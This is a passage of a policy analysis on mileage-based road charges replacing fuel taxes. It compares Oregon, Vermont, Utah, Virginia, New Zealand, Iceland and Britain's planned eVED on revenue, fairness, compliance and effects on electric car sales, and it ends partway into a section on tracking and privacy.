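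Letting drivers choose between a mileage charge and a flat fee will cost the state money, because each driver can pick the cheaper option. If one electric car owner drives 9,000 miles a year and another drives 25,000, they would owe $180 and $500 at 2 cents a mile, or $680 together. But the second can pay the $340 flat fee instead, so the state collects $520, nearly a quarter less. The second driver then pays about 1.4 cents a mile. Extra miles don't raise the fee, so it gives that driver no reason to drive less.

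How much Oregon loses depends on how many of its drivers exceed 17,000 miles a year. There may not be many, since the average Vermont car covers 10,804 miles a year and Oregon's average is probably similar. But the break-even point will fall if the fuel tax rises, because the rate per mile rises automatically with the tax while the law fixes the flat fee at $340. If legislators raise the fuel tax to 46 cents, everyone who drives between 14,800 and 17,000 miles will have a reason to switch to the flat fee.

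Oregon avoided this problem in its 2012 trial by setting the flat fee at $45 a month, equivalent to the charge for about 3,000 miles of driving. Drivers who wanted privacy could still choose the flat fee, but few could save money with it because they would have had to drive more than about 36,000 miles a year.

Nelson and Rowangould recommend that Vermont not offer a flat fee, because heavy drivers would choose it and weaken the link between payment and road use. They accept that a flat fee makes more sense in voluntary programmes, where it helps to attract drivers who would otherwise stay out. Utah and Virginia attract drivers by capping the mileage charge at the flat fee, so a driver who joins can save money but never pays more. In Virginia's first year, 49 per cent of participants saved at least half of the flat fee. The state gave up that revenue from people who already drove very little,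 and collected nothing extra from those who drove a lot.

Oregon's law also doesn't cover medium-duty electric vehicles or corporate fleets, which are among the heaviest users of its roads. Amazon, for example, won't pay the mileage charge or the flat fee on its roughly 11,200 electric delivery vans. Legislators ran out of time to set a rate for delivery vehicles and plan to return to it in 2027.

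### Who pays more after a switch?

When a mileage charge replaces a fuel tax, people with efficient cars pay more and people with inefficient ones pay less. Nelson and Rowangould calculated what each group would pay in Vermont for driving 11,000 miles a year. They set the charge at 1.4 cents a mile by dividing the average state fuel tax over five years (31.4 cents a gallon) by the average efficiency of the state's cars (23 miles per gallon) and rounding up.

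| Vehicle | Miles per gallon | State tax or fee now | Mileage charge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | electric | $89 | $154 | +$65 |
| Toyota Prius hybrid | 49.1 | $72 | $154 | +$82 |
| Subaru Outback | 24.3 | $145 | $154 | +$9 |
| Toyota Tacoma pickup | 19.8 | $178 | $154 | −$24 |
| Chevrolet Silverado pickup | 17.5 | $201 | $154 | −$47 |

This is awkward for anyone who wants the tax system to reward cleaner cars, because the Prius owner pays the largest increase and the Silverado owner gets the largest cut. A state could charge efficient cars less per mile, but Nelson and Rowangould point out that this would in effect recreate the fuel tax, along with its declining revenue.

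Rural people have to drive further than city drivers, so a common objection to mileage charges is that they hurt rural people. But rural people also tend to own less efficient vehicles, so they already pay more fuel tax per mile. Nelson and Rowangould estimate that rural households pay an average of nearly 1.8 cents a mile in state fuel tax, and conclude that many would save money under a mileage charge of 1.4 cents.

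The detailed figures suggest a smaller effect. A rural household with two petrol or diesel cars would pay $325 a year under the charge, up from $318 now, and an urban one would pay $269, up from $253. At 1.4 cents a mile, $325 covers about 23,200 miles, so the rural household now pays just under 1.4 cents a mile, not 1.8. The typical rural household would probably notice almost no change, and the savings would go to rural households with pickups and other inefficient vehicles.

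The rural objection is stronger for electric cars, whose owners now pay a flat fee in many states. Under a mileage charge, a rural Vermont household with one electric car would pay $182 a year instead of $89, and an urban one would pay $139. The rural bill would rise more because rural households drive more, and the flat fee doesn't rise with mileage. In Oregon, the mileage charge replaces a $145 annual registration surcharge on electric cars (Brennan 2025, *HB 3991 A Staff Measure Summary*), so owners who drive more than 7,250 miles a year will pay more than before.

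There is less evidence on low-income drivers. Hoskins and colleagues cite an earlier University of Vermont study that found lower-income drivers would bear a smaller share of a mileage charge than they do of fuel tax. This is plausible if poorer people tend to drive older cars that burn more fuel. A flat fee costs owners of old cars more per mile, because those cars are driven less. Vermont cars more than 21 years old average about 5,100 miles a year, compared with 12,600 for cars that are one or two years old.

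But these gains appear only if the charge replaces fuel tax for every car. Vermont and Oregon are both starting with electric cars, and Oregon will then add hybrids, so owners of old petrol cars will go on paying fuel tax. Drivers pay fuel tax in small amounts, but a mileage charge that the state collects once a year, at the car's inspection, could mean a single bill of $150 or more. Oregon's monthly invoices would spread the cost, at about $18 a month for a car driven 11,000 miles a year, but they require the accounts that make its system expensive to run.

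## What happened where drivers already pay by distance?

New Zealand and Iceland charge drivers by distance on a large scale. New Zealand has done so for diesel vehicles since the 1970s, and Iceland for every kind of vehicle since January 2026. Oregon, Utah and Virginia run voluntary schemes that cover few cars and raise little money.

| Scheme | Start | Vehicles charged | Rate for a light vehicle | Vehicles paying | Revenue a year |
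|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1970s; electric cars from April 2024 | Diesel, heavy, electric, plug-in hybrid | NZ$76 per 1,000 km | 1.18 million | About NZ$2 billion |
| Iceland | Early 2024; all vehicles from January 2026 | All | 6.95 krónur per km | Almost the whole fleet | 22 billion krónur (expected) |
| Oregon, voluntary | July 2015 | Mostly electric and hybrid | 2 cents a mile | 1,160 | Under $0.3 million (rough estimate) |
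| Utah | January 2020 | Electric | 1.11 cents a mile, up to $143.25 | 9,800 to 12,000 | $0.8 million |
| Virginia | July 2022 | Electric and fuel-efficient | 1.14 cents a mile for electric cars, up to $131.88 | 23,000 to 25,000 | $1.2 million |

New Zealand charges about 7 US cents a mile and Iceland about 9. These rates are much higher than the American ones because they replace a whole national fuel tax, while the American charges replace only a state's tax. A car driven 11,000 miles a year would owe about US$790 in New Zealand, $220 in Oregon and $122 in Utah. Utah once estimated that running an account costs $50 to $100 a year, which would use up much of a $122 bill but only a small part of a $790 one.

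### New Zealand's diesel vehicles

New Zealand taxes petrol when it enters the country but doesn't tax diesel this way, so owners of diesel vehicles pay road user charges instead. They buy licences in blocks of 1,000 km before they drive, and most display a paper licence on the windscreen. Parliament passed the first law for these charges in 1977, mainly to recover the cost of the damage heavy vehicles do to roads, and rates still vary with weight.

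New Zealand's distance charge and petrol tax each raise about NZ$2 billion a year, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), even though 3.3 million light vehicles run on petrol and only 1.18 million vehicles pay by distance. The distance charge probably raises more per vehicle mostly because 180,000 of the vehicles that pay it are heavy.

New Zealand's scheme is the best evidence that a government can collect a distance charge reliably, because it is compulsory, decades old and large. Some drivers still don't pay. The transport agency wrote off more than NZ$23 million of unpaid charges as bad debt in 2024-25, about 1.2 per cent of revenue. The true loss must be larger, because the write-offs exclude unpaid charges the agency never discovered. It sent 124,000 invoices for unpaid charges that year, and 48 per cent drew a penalty because the owner still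 hadn't paid after 60 days.

### Electric cars start to pay

New Zealand exempted light electric vehicles from road user charges in 2009, and planned to keep the exemption until they made up about 2 per cent of the light fleet, according to NZTA's *RUC for electric vehicles*. Since 1 April 2024, owners of electric cars have paid NZ$76 per 1,000 km. Owners of plug-in hybrids pay NZ$38 because they also pay tax on petrol, according to NZTA's *Electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids to start paying road user charges*. Drivers also pay an administration fee of up to NZ$13.71 per purchase, so an electric car owner who buys 1,000 km at a time can pay 18 per cent more than the charge alone.

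Autofile reports that by 4 June 2024, two months after the start, owners had bought licences for 93,261 of the 105,105 affected vehicles, or 89 per cent. Owners of the rest risked a NZ$200 fine and a 10 per cent penalty on what they owed. The *New Zealand Herald* estimated the lost revenue at about NZ$15 million a year, or roughly NZ$1,270 per unlicensed vehicle.

That estimate looks a little high. The transport ministry forecast that light electric vehicles would bring in NZ$84 million in 2024-25 and plug-in hybrids NZ$19 million (Skinner, 2024). That is about NZ$980 for each of the 105,105 vehicles, which would put the gap closer to NZ$12 million. Some of the missing owners were probably late rather than refusing to pay.

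Owners of electric cars complained that they paid more tax than owners of efficient petrol cars, and they were right. The petrol tax is about 70 cents a litre, according to Transporting New Zealand's *Iceland the first cab off the rank with universal RUC* (2026), so the comparison for 1,000 km looks roughly like this:

| Car | Tax per 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| Hybrid, 4 litres per 100 km | NZ$28 |
| Petrol car, 7 litres per 100 km | NZ$49 |
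| Petrol car, 11 litres per 100 km | NZ$77 |
| Electric car | NZ$76 |

The parliamentary committee that examined the law concluded that drivers of efficient cars were paying too little petrol tax and that every car should move to the distance charge.

When a New Zealander replaces a petrol car with an electric one, the government collects slightly more tax on average, because the distance rate is a little higher than the typical petrol car's tax per kilometre. Britain and most American states lose most or all of the fuel tax when drivers make the same switch. The ministry expects petrol tax revenue to peak around 2035 and then decline, while revenue from light vehicles that pay by distance keeps growing.

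### Did the charge reduce electric car sales?

In 2024, the year the charge began, registrations of battery-electric cars fell by 71 per cent, and their share of all car registrations fell from 11.5 per cent to 4.0 per cent, according to *Our take on the latest Car registrations (Wed 8 Jan 2025)* (2025) by the economics consultancy Infometrics.

Other things changed besides the charge. At the end of 2023 the government scrapped the Clean Car Discount, which had taken up to NZ$8,625 off the price of an electric car. The economy was also weak, and total car registrations fell by 18 per cent to their lowest since 2013. If battery cars had kept their share of that smaller market, their registrations would still have fallen by about 4,700, a quarter of the actual fall.

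The timing suggests that the end of the subsidy caused most of the remaining fall in sales. New Zealanders registered 3,469 new battery cars in December 2023 and only 244 in January 2024, according to Driven Car Guide's *EV sales plunge, petrol and diesel vehicles surge*. The distance charge didn't start until April. Sales recovered a little after January, to an average of about 560 a month through November, based on the NZ Herald's count of 5,861 for the first eleven months of 2024. The average over the same months of 2023 was about 1,650.

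The January figure exaggerates the effect of losing the subsidy, because many people had bought in December to get the discount before it ended. Buyers also knew in January that the charge was coming, which may already have put some of them off, so dates alone can't separate the effects of the two policies.

At NZ$76 per 1,000 km, a driver would have to cover about 113,000 km to pay as much in charges as the largest discount was worth. At 12,000 km a year, that would take more than nine years. Buyers also tend to notice a car's price more than its running costs. Gareth Kiernan, chief forecaster at Infometrics, told RNZ (2024) that the discount had a substantial effect.

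Sales of battery cars stayed low in 2025, at just over 9,000, compared with 26,000 in 2023, according to RNZ's *The EV slowdown* (2026). RNZ's main interviewee, who runs a car-charging company, blamed the government for ending the discount, introducing the charge and later weakening the emissions rules for importers. The government blamed global trends and tight household budgets.

Sales then recovered in 2026 with the charge still in place. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up 22.7 per cent of new light vehicle registrations in October, up from 8.9 per cent a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand electric vehicle registrations surge amid higher fuel prices* (2026). Buyers had ordered some of these cars in March, when dealers ran short of stock after the Iran conflict began. But the charge was the same in both Octobers, so it doesn't stop people from buying electric cars when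 petrol is expensive.

The charge probably reduced sales modestly, and much less than the loss of the discount did. Nobody has measured its separate effect precisely. A government that wants to avoid this confusion could leave a year or two between ending a subsidy and starting a charge.

### Why petrol cars haven't moved yet

New Zealand's cabinet agreed in July 2024 to start moving petrol cars onto the distance charge in 2027. In June 2025 it decided instead to let private companies develop easier ways to pay, and to move petrol cars only after those services were working well.

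They made this decision because the existing system was designed for far fewer vehicles. More than four million would have to use it, and it has no monthly or estimated bills. Petrol drivers, who now pay when they fill the tank, would have to watch their odometers and buy licences in advance. The ministry concluded that the extra cost and effort for drivers would probably outweigh any gain in fairness to them. It also calculated that if compliance fell by 5 per cent, the government would lose NZ$200 million a year once every vehicle paid by distance.

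The plan now has no firm date. The National Party, which led the government at the time, said in *Modernising road funding* (2025) that ministers would assess the improved system in 2027 before deciding what to do about the remaining 3.5 million vehicles. A request for ideas from possible providers drew 44 responses, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Road user charges system*. The bill that prepares for the change was still awaiting its third reading in August 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Land Transport (Revenue) Amendment Bill* (2026).

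New Zealand's experience also shows that a distance charge doesn't protect revenue if ministers won't raise the rate. In August 2026 the government cancelled a 12-cent-a-litre rise in petrol tax planned for January 2027 and put off the matching rise in distance charges until 2028, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand gov't cancels 2027 fuel tax hike* (2026). The government expects to spend NZ$1.476 billion to replace the road fund's lost petrol tax. The transport minister said inflation had cut the value of the petrol tax by about 20 per cent since 2020, while the cost of transport projects had risen by as much as 45 per cent.

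A distance charge solves the problem of falling fuel sales, but if ministers freeze the rate, inflation will erode its real value, as it did with Britain's fuel duty.

### Iceland charges every vehicle

Iceland began charging electric cars, plug-in hybrids and hydrogen cars by the kilometre in early 2024. Parliament voted in December 2025 to extend the charge to all vehicles, as CiTTi Magazine's *Iceland moves to nationwide fuel neutral per kilometre charging* reports, and the change took effect on 1 January 2026. The government abolished its fuel tax on the same day, and pump prices fell by about 30 per cent.

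Motorists in Iceland still pay carbon tax on fuel, so they have a small incentive to burn less petrol, although the country removed the larger one. The bill that introduced the distance charge also proposed raising the carbon tax, according to RegFollower.

According to Road Pricing's blog post *Iceland's world first* (2026), Iceland charges 6.95 krónur (about 5.7 US cents) per kilometre for every vehicle of up to 3.5 tonnes, whatever it runs on. The rate rises with weight to 45.17 krónur for lorries over 31 tonnes, though electric and hydrogen lorries get an 80 per cent discount for five years.

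The change raised taxes for drivers of efficient petrol cars and lowered them for drivers of inefficient ones. The fuel tax was about 70 US cents a litre, so someone driving 1,000 km in a car that burns 6 litres per 100 km used to pay about $42 in tax and now pays $57. In a car that burns 12 litres per 100 km, the tax fell from $84 to $57. Drivers pay about the same as before if their car burns about 8 litres per 100 km.

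Iceland's government expects the distance charge to raise about 22 billion krónur a year (US$180 million), roughly what the fuel tax raised, but the actual amount will depend on whether people pay. Iceland bills drivers who don't report their mileage for an estimated distance, whereas in New Zealand owners who do nothing just don't pay. Icelanders who drive more than the estimate could delay paying part of what they owe by not reporting, but a mechanic reads the odometer at the annual inspection that most vehicles have.

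Road Pricing, a blog whose author favours this kind of charge, considers it too early to judge compliance and suggests watching whether rural drivers comply less or whether some people stop registering their vehicles. The caution seems right, since the scheme had been running for six weeks when the post appeared.

The effect on sales of electric cars is a little clearer. According to the same post, the charge appears to have reduced them at first. Battery cars still made up about a third of new cars in 2025, the second year of the charge, and plug-in hybrids another 21 per cent. That share is far higher than New Zealand's, so a country can evidently switch rapidly to electric cars while charging drivers by distance.

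Iceland took less than five years to go from first showing interest in distance charges to applying them to its whole fleet, largely without a trial. It had advantages that few countries share. About 400,000 people live there, most of them around the capital, and hardly any cars cross its borders, so it doesn't need to know where a car was driven. Starting with electric cars also let officials test the billing on about a sixth of the fleet.

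### Utah and Virginia let drivers choose

Both states cap the mileage charge at their flat annual fee, so people who drive the least have the most to gain from joining.

The figures for Utah fit this pattern. Hoskins and colleagues, who interviewed officials in each state, report projected revenue of $800,000 a year from about 12,000 drivers. That is about $67 per driver, the charge for 6,000 miles, whereas a typical driver who covered 11,000 miles would owe $122. If enrolment is closer to Mooberry's figure of 9,800, the average rises to $82, or about 7,400 miles, which is still low. Drivers who joined partway through the year would lower the average, but probably don't explain the whole difference.

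Those drivers would otherwise have paid the flat fee of $143.25, so Utah loses money on the scheme:

| Utah, per year | 12,000 drivers | 9,800 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fees they would have paid | $1.72 million | $1.40 million |
| Mileage charges they pay | $0.80 million | $0.80 million |
| Revenue given up | $0.92 million | $0.60 million |
| Running cost | $0.44 million | $0.44 million |
| Total cost to the state | $1.36 million | $1.04 million |

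Virginia's scheme brings in about $100,000 a month but costs around $200,000 a month to run. Drivers who saved at least half of their fee in the first year must have driven no more than 5,800 miles each, half the distance the flat fee assumes.

Under Virginia's present contract, enrolling more drivers would increase the program's loss. The state pays its contractor $85,000 a month plus $5 for each vehicle. The $5 also seems to be monthly, because 25,000 vehicles would then bring the monthly total to $210,000, close to the reported cost. At that rate, the state pays $60 a year for each vehicle, but the average participant pays only $48.

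These schemes raise little partly because drivers join to save money, but mostly because few drivers join. Even if all 12,000 of Utah's participants paid the full fee, the state would get $1.7 million from them, compared with the $11.3 million its flat fee raises. In Virginia the flat fee raises about $100 million, over eighty times as much as the mileage option, because it is compulsory and applies to every car that gets at least 25 miles per gallon.

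State officials told Hoskins and colleagues that they wanted to learn how to run a distance charge, not to raise money. But the optional scheme costs Virginia revenue, so the state has little reason to promote it, and it could well stay small.

Voluntary schemes also provide little evidence about evasion, since people who don't want to pay never join. One Utah policymaker dismissed fraud, saying "it would require a lot of work to save a couple bucks." That is plausible for a bill of $67, but New Zealand's drivers owe many times as much, and some of them don't pay.

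Hawaii is a better test of compulsory charging for ordinary cars. It began charging electric vehicles by distance in July 2025 and reads their odometers at the annual inspection, a method Vermont plans to copy. Hoskins and colleagues left Hawaii out of their case studies because its geography is so unlike Vermont's, but its results will still be useful for judging cost and compliance.

### Oregon moves from volunteers to everyone

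Oregon's voluntary per-mile charge, OReGO, had about 700 vehicles enrolled in 2020 and 1,160 in June 2026. Reason Foundation's *Oregon advances per-mile road fees to replace gas taxes*, which supports such charges, concedes that an optional programme hasn't attracted enough interest to solve the funding problem.

If all 1,160 cars in OReGO were electric and each covered 11,000 miles, their owners would owe about $255,000 a year. But Oregon waives its extra registration fee of $145 for electric cars that join, so the state would give up about $168,000. The private account companies would keep 40 per cent of the revenue, or another $102,000, leaving Oregon about $15,000 worse off. Including hybrids would change these numbers, since their owners pay lower fees and get credit for fuel tax, but probably not enough to make OReGO a useful source of money.

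Streetsblog USA's *The End of Gas Pain?* concludes that OReGO showed that the technology works and that drivers can manage enrolment and billing. The evidence supports this for volunteers, but it doesn't show how many of Oregon's other drivers will send in their mileage and pay on time.

Oregon's compulsory charge starts in July 2027. In its October 2025 forecast, which Mooberry reproduces, the state projected gross revenue of $16.5 million in fiscal 2028 and $91.2 million in fiscal 2029, the first year that includes hybrids. The 2029 figure is more than 350 times what the volunteers would owe.

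The forecast is probably too high. It appears to assume 2.3 cents a mile, the rate planned before voters rejected a higher fuel tax. At the current 2 cents, the $91.2 million would fall to about $79 million. Oregon will also have to subtract the fuel tax credit for hybrids from this gross figure, if the forecast doesn't already include that deduction. That might explain why the estimate of $67 million for the two-year budget is lower than the forecast for fiscal 2029 alone. Streetsblog USA expects the first revenue only in 2029, with larger increases between 2031 and 2035.

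Non-payment could reduce revenue further. If 11 per cent of Oregon's drivers failed to pay, as in New Zealand's first two months, the state would lose about $9 million of the $79 million. Enrolling cars at registration should help, but Oregon has only ever collected this charge from volunteers.

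## Why will Britain's mileage charge recover only part of the fuel duty it loses?

From April 2028 Britain will charge 3 pence for every mile driven in a fully electric car and 1.5 pence for every mile in a plug-in hybrid. The OBR projects that this charge, called Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED), will replace about a quarter of the fuel duty lost as drivers go electric.

The charge will recover only part of the lost duty because ministers set the rate at half of what a petrol driver pays in duty per mile, left out vans and lorries, and tied future increases to consumer prices instead of earnings.

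The UK government announced the charge in the November 2025 Budget and settled most of its design the following July in *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026). The charge will be 3 pence a mile for hydrogen cars and 1.5 pence for range extenders, which are electric cars with a small engine that generates electricity. Campervans, hearses and petrol cars converted to electric will be exempt at first. The Treasury expects the charge to affect about 5.6 million vehicles in its first year, according to the UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026).

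### One driver's bill

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) already collects vehicle excise duty each year and will collect eVED at the same time. Drivers won't need an account with a private company, as in Oregon, or a device in the car.

Suppose a driver's vehicle tax falls due in June 2028 and the odometer reads 20,000 miles. The driver enters that reading and estimates the mileage for the coming year. The OBR expects the average battery car to cover 8,500 miles in 2028-29, according to TransportXtra's *OBR on changes to the taxation of electric vehicles*. At 3 pence a mile, that costs £255 on top of the ordinary vehicle tax. The driver can pay it all at once, every six months or monthly. Monthly direct debits carry a 5 per cent surcharge, which would bring the total to £267.75, or £22.31 a month.

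In June 2029 the odometer reads 29,500, which is 1,000 miles more than the driver paid for. DVLA charges for the extra miles at the rate that applies by then. If prices have risen by 2 per cent, the rate is 3.06 pence and the balancing payment is £30.60. A driver who expects to exceed the miles paid for can top up during the year instead.

If the odometer reads only 27,500, the driver has 1,000 unused miles, and DVLA takes them off the next year's bill. DVLA pays a cash refund only if it exceeds £100, the driver's finances have changed unexpectedly, and the driver declares a risk of hardship. At 3 pence a mile, £100 covers 3,333 miles, so someone who paid for 8,500 would have to drive fewer than about 5,170. In the government's own example of a hardship refund, the driver gets £60, which the £100 minimum would seem to rule out.

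DVLA will check these readings against the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test that most cars take from the age of three (four in Northern Ireland). A driver can't enter a figure lower than the one on the last MOT.

### Why only a quarter comes back

A petrol car that burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres pays just under 6 pence a mile in fuel duty at the present rate. The same sum gives these annual bills for 8,500 miles:

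| Car | Fuel duty and eVED per mile | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, at the present duty rate | 6.0p | £507 |
| Petrol, at the rate planned from July 2027 | 6.8p | £580 |
| Plug-in hybrid, half its miles on electricity, present duty | 4.5p | £381 |
| Plug-in hybrid, 27.6% of its miles on electricity, present duty | 5.8p | £495 |
| Fully electric | 3.0p | £255 |

When the owner of the petrol car switches to an electric one, the Treasury loses £507 a year and gets £255 back. If ministers go through with the fuel duty rise planned for July 2027, it will lose £580 and still get £255 back, or 44 per cent of the loss. The UK government's *Consultation on the introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* gives an average of £480 a year for drivers who pay fuel duty, a little below the £507 in this example.

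The rate for plug-in hybrids suits a car that runs on electricity half the time, because its total tax falls midway between that of a petrol car and an electric one. But many hybrids run mostly on petrol. The campaign group T&E, using a European Commission figure, puts the share of miles that plug-in hybrids drive on electricity at 27.6 per cent. At that share, a hybrid driver would pay almost as much tax as a petrol driver, and below about a quarter would pay more. These sums assume that a hybrid's engine burns as much fuel per mile as an ordinary car's.

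Vans and lorries contribute about 35 per cent of fuel duty. The government left them out of the mileage charge because fewer of them have gone electric so far. But they are due to go electric too, and under present plans those that do will not pay the charge.

Most of the shortfall arises because the charge applies only to cars and is set at half the rate of fuel duty. Cars pay 65 per cent of fuel duty, so a half-rate charge on them should recover about a third of the total. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) puts the figure at a quarter because the rate will rise only with consumer prices. It calculates that the charge would recover about a third if the rate rose with earnings.

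Fuel duty now raises £24 billion a year, so a quarter of it is £6 billion and a third is £8 billion. Charging cars the full 6 pence would recover about two-thirds, or somewhat less once the higher charge put some people off electric cars. To recover the rest, the government would have to charge vans and lorries too.

### Prices or earnings?

The rate is linked to prices, so the average driver will pay the equivalent of £255 in 2028 money for as long as the policy lasts. But the economy normally grows faster than prices, and so do the wages that make up much of the cost of public services. A tax that only keeps up with prices therefore pays for a smaller share of public spending every year.

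The difference is tiny at first. The OBR assumes that productivity will grow by an average of 1.4 per cent a year over the next 50 years, and if earnings grow at the same pace above inflation, the two rules diverge like this:

| Year | Rate linked to prices (2028 money) | Rate linked to earnings (2028 money) | Bill for 8,500 miles, linked to earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028-29 | 3.0p | 3.0p | £255 |
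| 2038-39 | 3.0p | 3.4p | £293 |
| 2048-49 | 3.0p | 4.0p | £337 |
| 2075-76 | 3.0p | 5.8p | £490 |

After twenty years the earnings-linked rate is about a third higher than the price-linked rate, which is also the gap between the OBR's two results. By 2075-76 it is nearly double. So the estimate that the charge recovers a quarter of lost fuel duty probably applies to the middle decades of the projection, and the price-linked charge would recover less towards the end.

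Linking eVED to earnings rather than prices would cost drivers of electric cars more, particularly if ministers keep fuel duty frozen. If they do, and inflation is 2 per cent, a price-linked eVED would rise from half of what a petrol driver pays per mile to about three-quarters after twenty years. An earnings-linked one would rise to the full amount. Few petrol cars should be left by the late 2040s, but people choosing a car in the 2030s would see the tax advantage of electric cars shrinking.

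Either rule works only if ministers follow it. If they froze eVED for fifteen years, as they have fuel duty, and inflation ran at 2 per cent, the 3 pence rate would fall to about 2.2 pence in real terms.

### How much it will raise, and where the money goes

The Treasury expects eVED to raise £1.1 billion in 2028-29, £1.4 billion in 2029-30 and £1.9 billion in 2030-31. The Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast, published with the October 2026 Budget, expects the charge to add more than £2 billion to vehicle tax receipts by 2031-32.

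The first-year figure works out at a little under £200 per vehicle. That is less than £255 partly because plug-in hybrids pay half, and partly because drivers start to pay only when they first renew their vehicle tax after April 2028. Someone whose renewal falls in March 2029 seems to avoid the charge for almost a year.

The government says it is putting around 80 per cent of the first three years' revenue back into support for electric cars. The charge should raise £4.4 billion over those years, so about £3.5 billion will go on support, leaving £0.9 billion, which is less than fuel duty raises in a fortnight.

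The support is part of a package worth over £7.5 billion over ten years. It includes £1.3 billion more for the Electric Car Grant, which reduces the price of a new car, and £200 million for charging points. The government also raised the price threshold for the vehicle tax supplement on new electric cars from £40,000 to £50,000. A further £1.5 billion goes to Drive35, a programme for British car manufacturing.

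So eVED will do very little for the public finances before 2031, and decisions about fuel duty will matter far more in that period. Keeping fuel duty frozen would cost the government £4 billion a year, about twice what eVED will raise in the best year of the forecast.

### The effect on electric car sales

In November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated that the charge would reduce electric car sales by around 440,000 over the forecast period, and that other Budget measures would offset 320,000 of that loss. Its report originally gave the second figure as 130,000, but the OBR corrected it the same day.

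The corrected estimates are:

| Electric car sales, 2025-26 to 2030-31 | Number |
|---|---|
| Lost because of eVED | 440,000 |
| Regained through grants and other Budget measures | 320,000 |
| Net loss | 120,000 |

The mistake made the net loss look like 310,000. According to GB News' *Budget 2025*, a Department for Transport source also disputed the 440,000 figure, but the OBR's correction did not change it. The government uses the corrected net figure, which a Treasury minister gave in an answer to Parliament in December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electric Vehicles* (2025). The Treasury describes this figure as only 2 per cent of expected sales.

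That 2 per cent depends on the grants, which will end when the government has spent the money. The charge is permanent, so the effect on sales could grow later unless electric cars are cheap enough by then to sell without grants.

The mileage charge, eVED, would raise running costs by the largest proportion for people who charge their cars at home overnight. They pay about 2 pence a mile for electricity, and eVED would take that to 5 pence, according to Which?'s *Electric cars and plug-in hybrids to be hit with pay-per-mile tax*. That is still less than a typical petrol driver pays per mile in fuel duty alone.

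Between the charge's announcement on 26 November 2025 and the end of March 2026, buyers took almost 18,000 more electric cars than the OBR had forecast, an excess of over 10 per cent. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody has paid the charge yet. Grants, which were available throughout, and the jump in petrol prices after the Iran conflict began in February may have raised sales. Buyers also could not avoid the charge by buying early, because eVED will apply to cars already on the road as well as new ones.

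The electric car sales that the charge prevents harm the climate more than the budget. A driver who keeps a petrol car because of the charge goes on paying about £507 a year in fuel duty, instead of switching to an electric car and paying £255 in eVED. If 120,000 drivers did this, the Treasury would collect about £30 million a year more than if they had all switched.

### What drivers and companies objected to

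The government consulted on the design from 26 November 2025 to 18 March 2026 and received 5,133 responses, 92 per cent of them from individuals. Respondents agreed that people who drive more should pay more, but were much less happy about the timing, the paperwork and the plan to charge some groups.

| Objection | Government's decision |
|---|---|
| The charge will slow the switch to electric cars | Keep the rate and the start date, and rely on grants |
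| New cars would need special mileage checks | Dropped the checks |
| Fleets can't estimate and report car by car | Allowed estimated readings, bulk licensing and bulk payment |
| Plug-in hybrids pay tax twice on petrol miles | No change |
| Drivers pay for miles abroad | No change |
| Unpaid miles pass to the buyer of a used car | Let sellers settle first, with refunds on sale to come later |
| Rural and other high-mileage drivers pay more | No change |
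| Drivers may tamper with odometers | Create new offences and require a working odometer |

The government conceded most on administration. Cars under three years old don't have an MOT, so the government had planned to send them for separate mileage checks. Drivers objected to the cost and trouble, and leasing companies didn't want to recall cars from their customers. DVLA will now rely on owners' own readings until the first MOT, though it can order a check if it suspects fraud.

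This makes the charge simpler but easier to cheat. If electric car sales rise steadily to the 1.6 million a year that the government expects in 2030-31, about two in five of the cars subject to eVED at its launch will be too new to have a verified mileage reading.

Suppose the owner of a new car drives 8,500 miles a year but reports 4,000. At the first MOT, after three years, DVLA would find 13,500 unpaid miles, which would cost about £430 with inflation at 2 per cent. Paying on time would have cost £413. Unless DVLA also imposes a penalty for the false readings, the owner would pay only about £17 more for delaying payment by up to three years. An owner who sells the car before the MOT can leave the bill to the buyer.

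Buyers will be able to protect themselves by comparing the miles paid for on a car with its odometer. Leasing companies wanted DVLA to settle the whole account whenever a car changes hands, as it does with ordinary vehicle tax. The government agrees that this would be better, but says DVLA's old computer systems can't do it by 2028. For now, a seller can pay off a debt before the sale, but has to recover any credit through the price of the car.

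Fleets can use estimates based on the mileage in the lease contract instead of chasing drivers for readings, which answers much of their complaint about administration. But Salisbury (2026), in *Government softens eVED proposals after industry backlash*, reports that the industry still thinks the tax could slow the move to electric vehicles.

The government made almost no concessions on who pays or how much. The consumer group Which? called it unfair to charge hybrid drivers both fuel duty and eVED, and pointed out that drivers in Northern Ireland often cross the border. The government replied that asking hybrid owners to report electric and petrol miles separately would be impractical, and that only about 2 per cent of car mileage is abroad. It has also ruled out charging by location, for privacy reasons, so it cannot exempt miles driven abroad. The charge on those miles would be about £5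 a year for the average electric car, but far more for someone who commutes from Newry to Dublin.

Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, took no position on taxing mileage but warned the government against disadvantaging some groups of drivers. Others pointed to people who can't charge at home and pay much more at public chargers. The government answered that rural and high-mileage drivers already pay more fuel duty and get no exemption. That is a fair reply about distance, but it doesn't address the cost of public charging, which the government has left to a separate review due this autumn.

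The October 2026 Budget doesn't seem to have changed any of these decisions. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) concentrates on energy costs and rejects broad tax rises, and the OBR's forecast still has eVED starting in April 2028.

The government promised two further announcements by the end of 2026. One will set out more situations in which drivers can get refunds, such as selling or scrapping a car. The other will explain how owners can opt to have their cars send mileage to DVLA automatically, which would spare them the readings and could let fleets pay on more accurate figures. Neither seems to have appeared by early December.

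## How did worries about tracking shape mileage charges?

DVLA will ask drivers for one odometer reading a year, although Britain could have had most modern electric cars report every journey over the mobile network. The single reading makes the charge cruder, but it addresses an old fear that a government that counts people's miles will also find out where they go.

### What each recording method reveals

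In a nine-month trial that began in July 2016, California offered volunteers a range of recording methods, from one that revealed almost nothing to one that tracked the car's location.

| Method | What it records | What the data could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time permit | Nothing; the driver buys 10, 30 or 90 days of driving | That someone is using the car |
| Odometer reading | Total distance | How much the car is driven |
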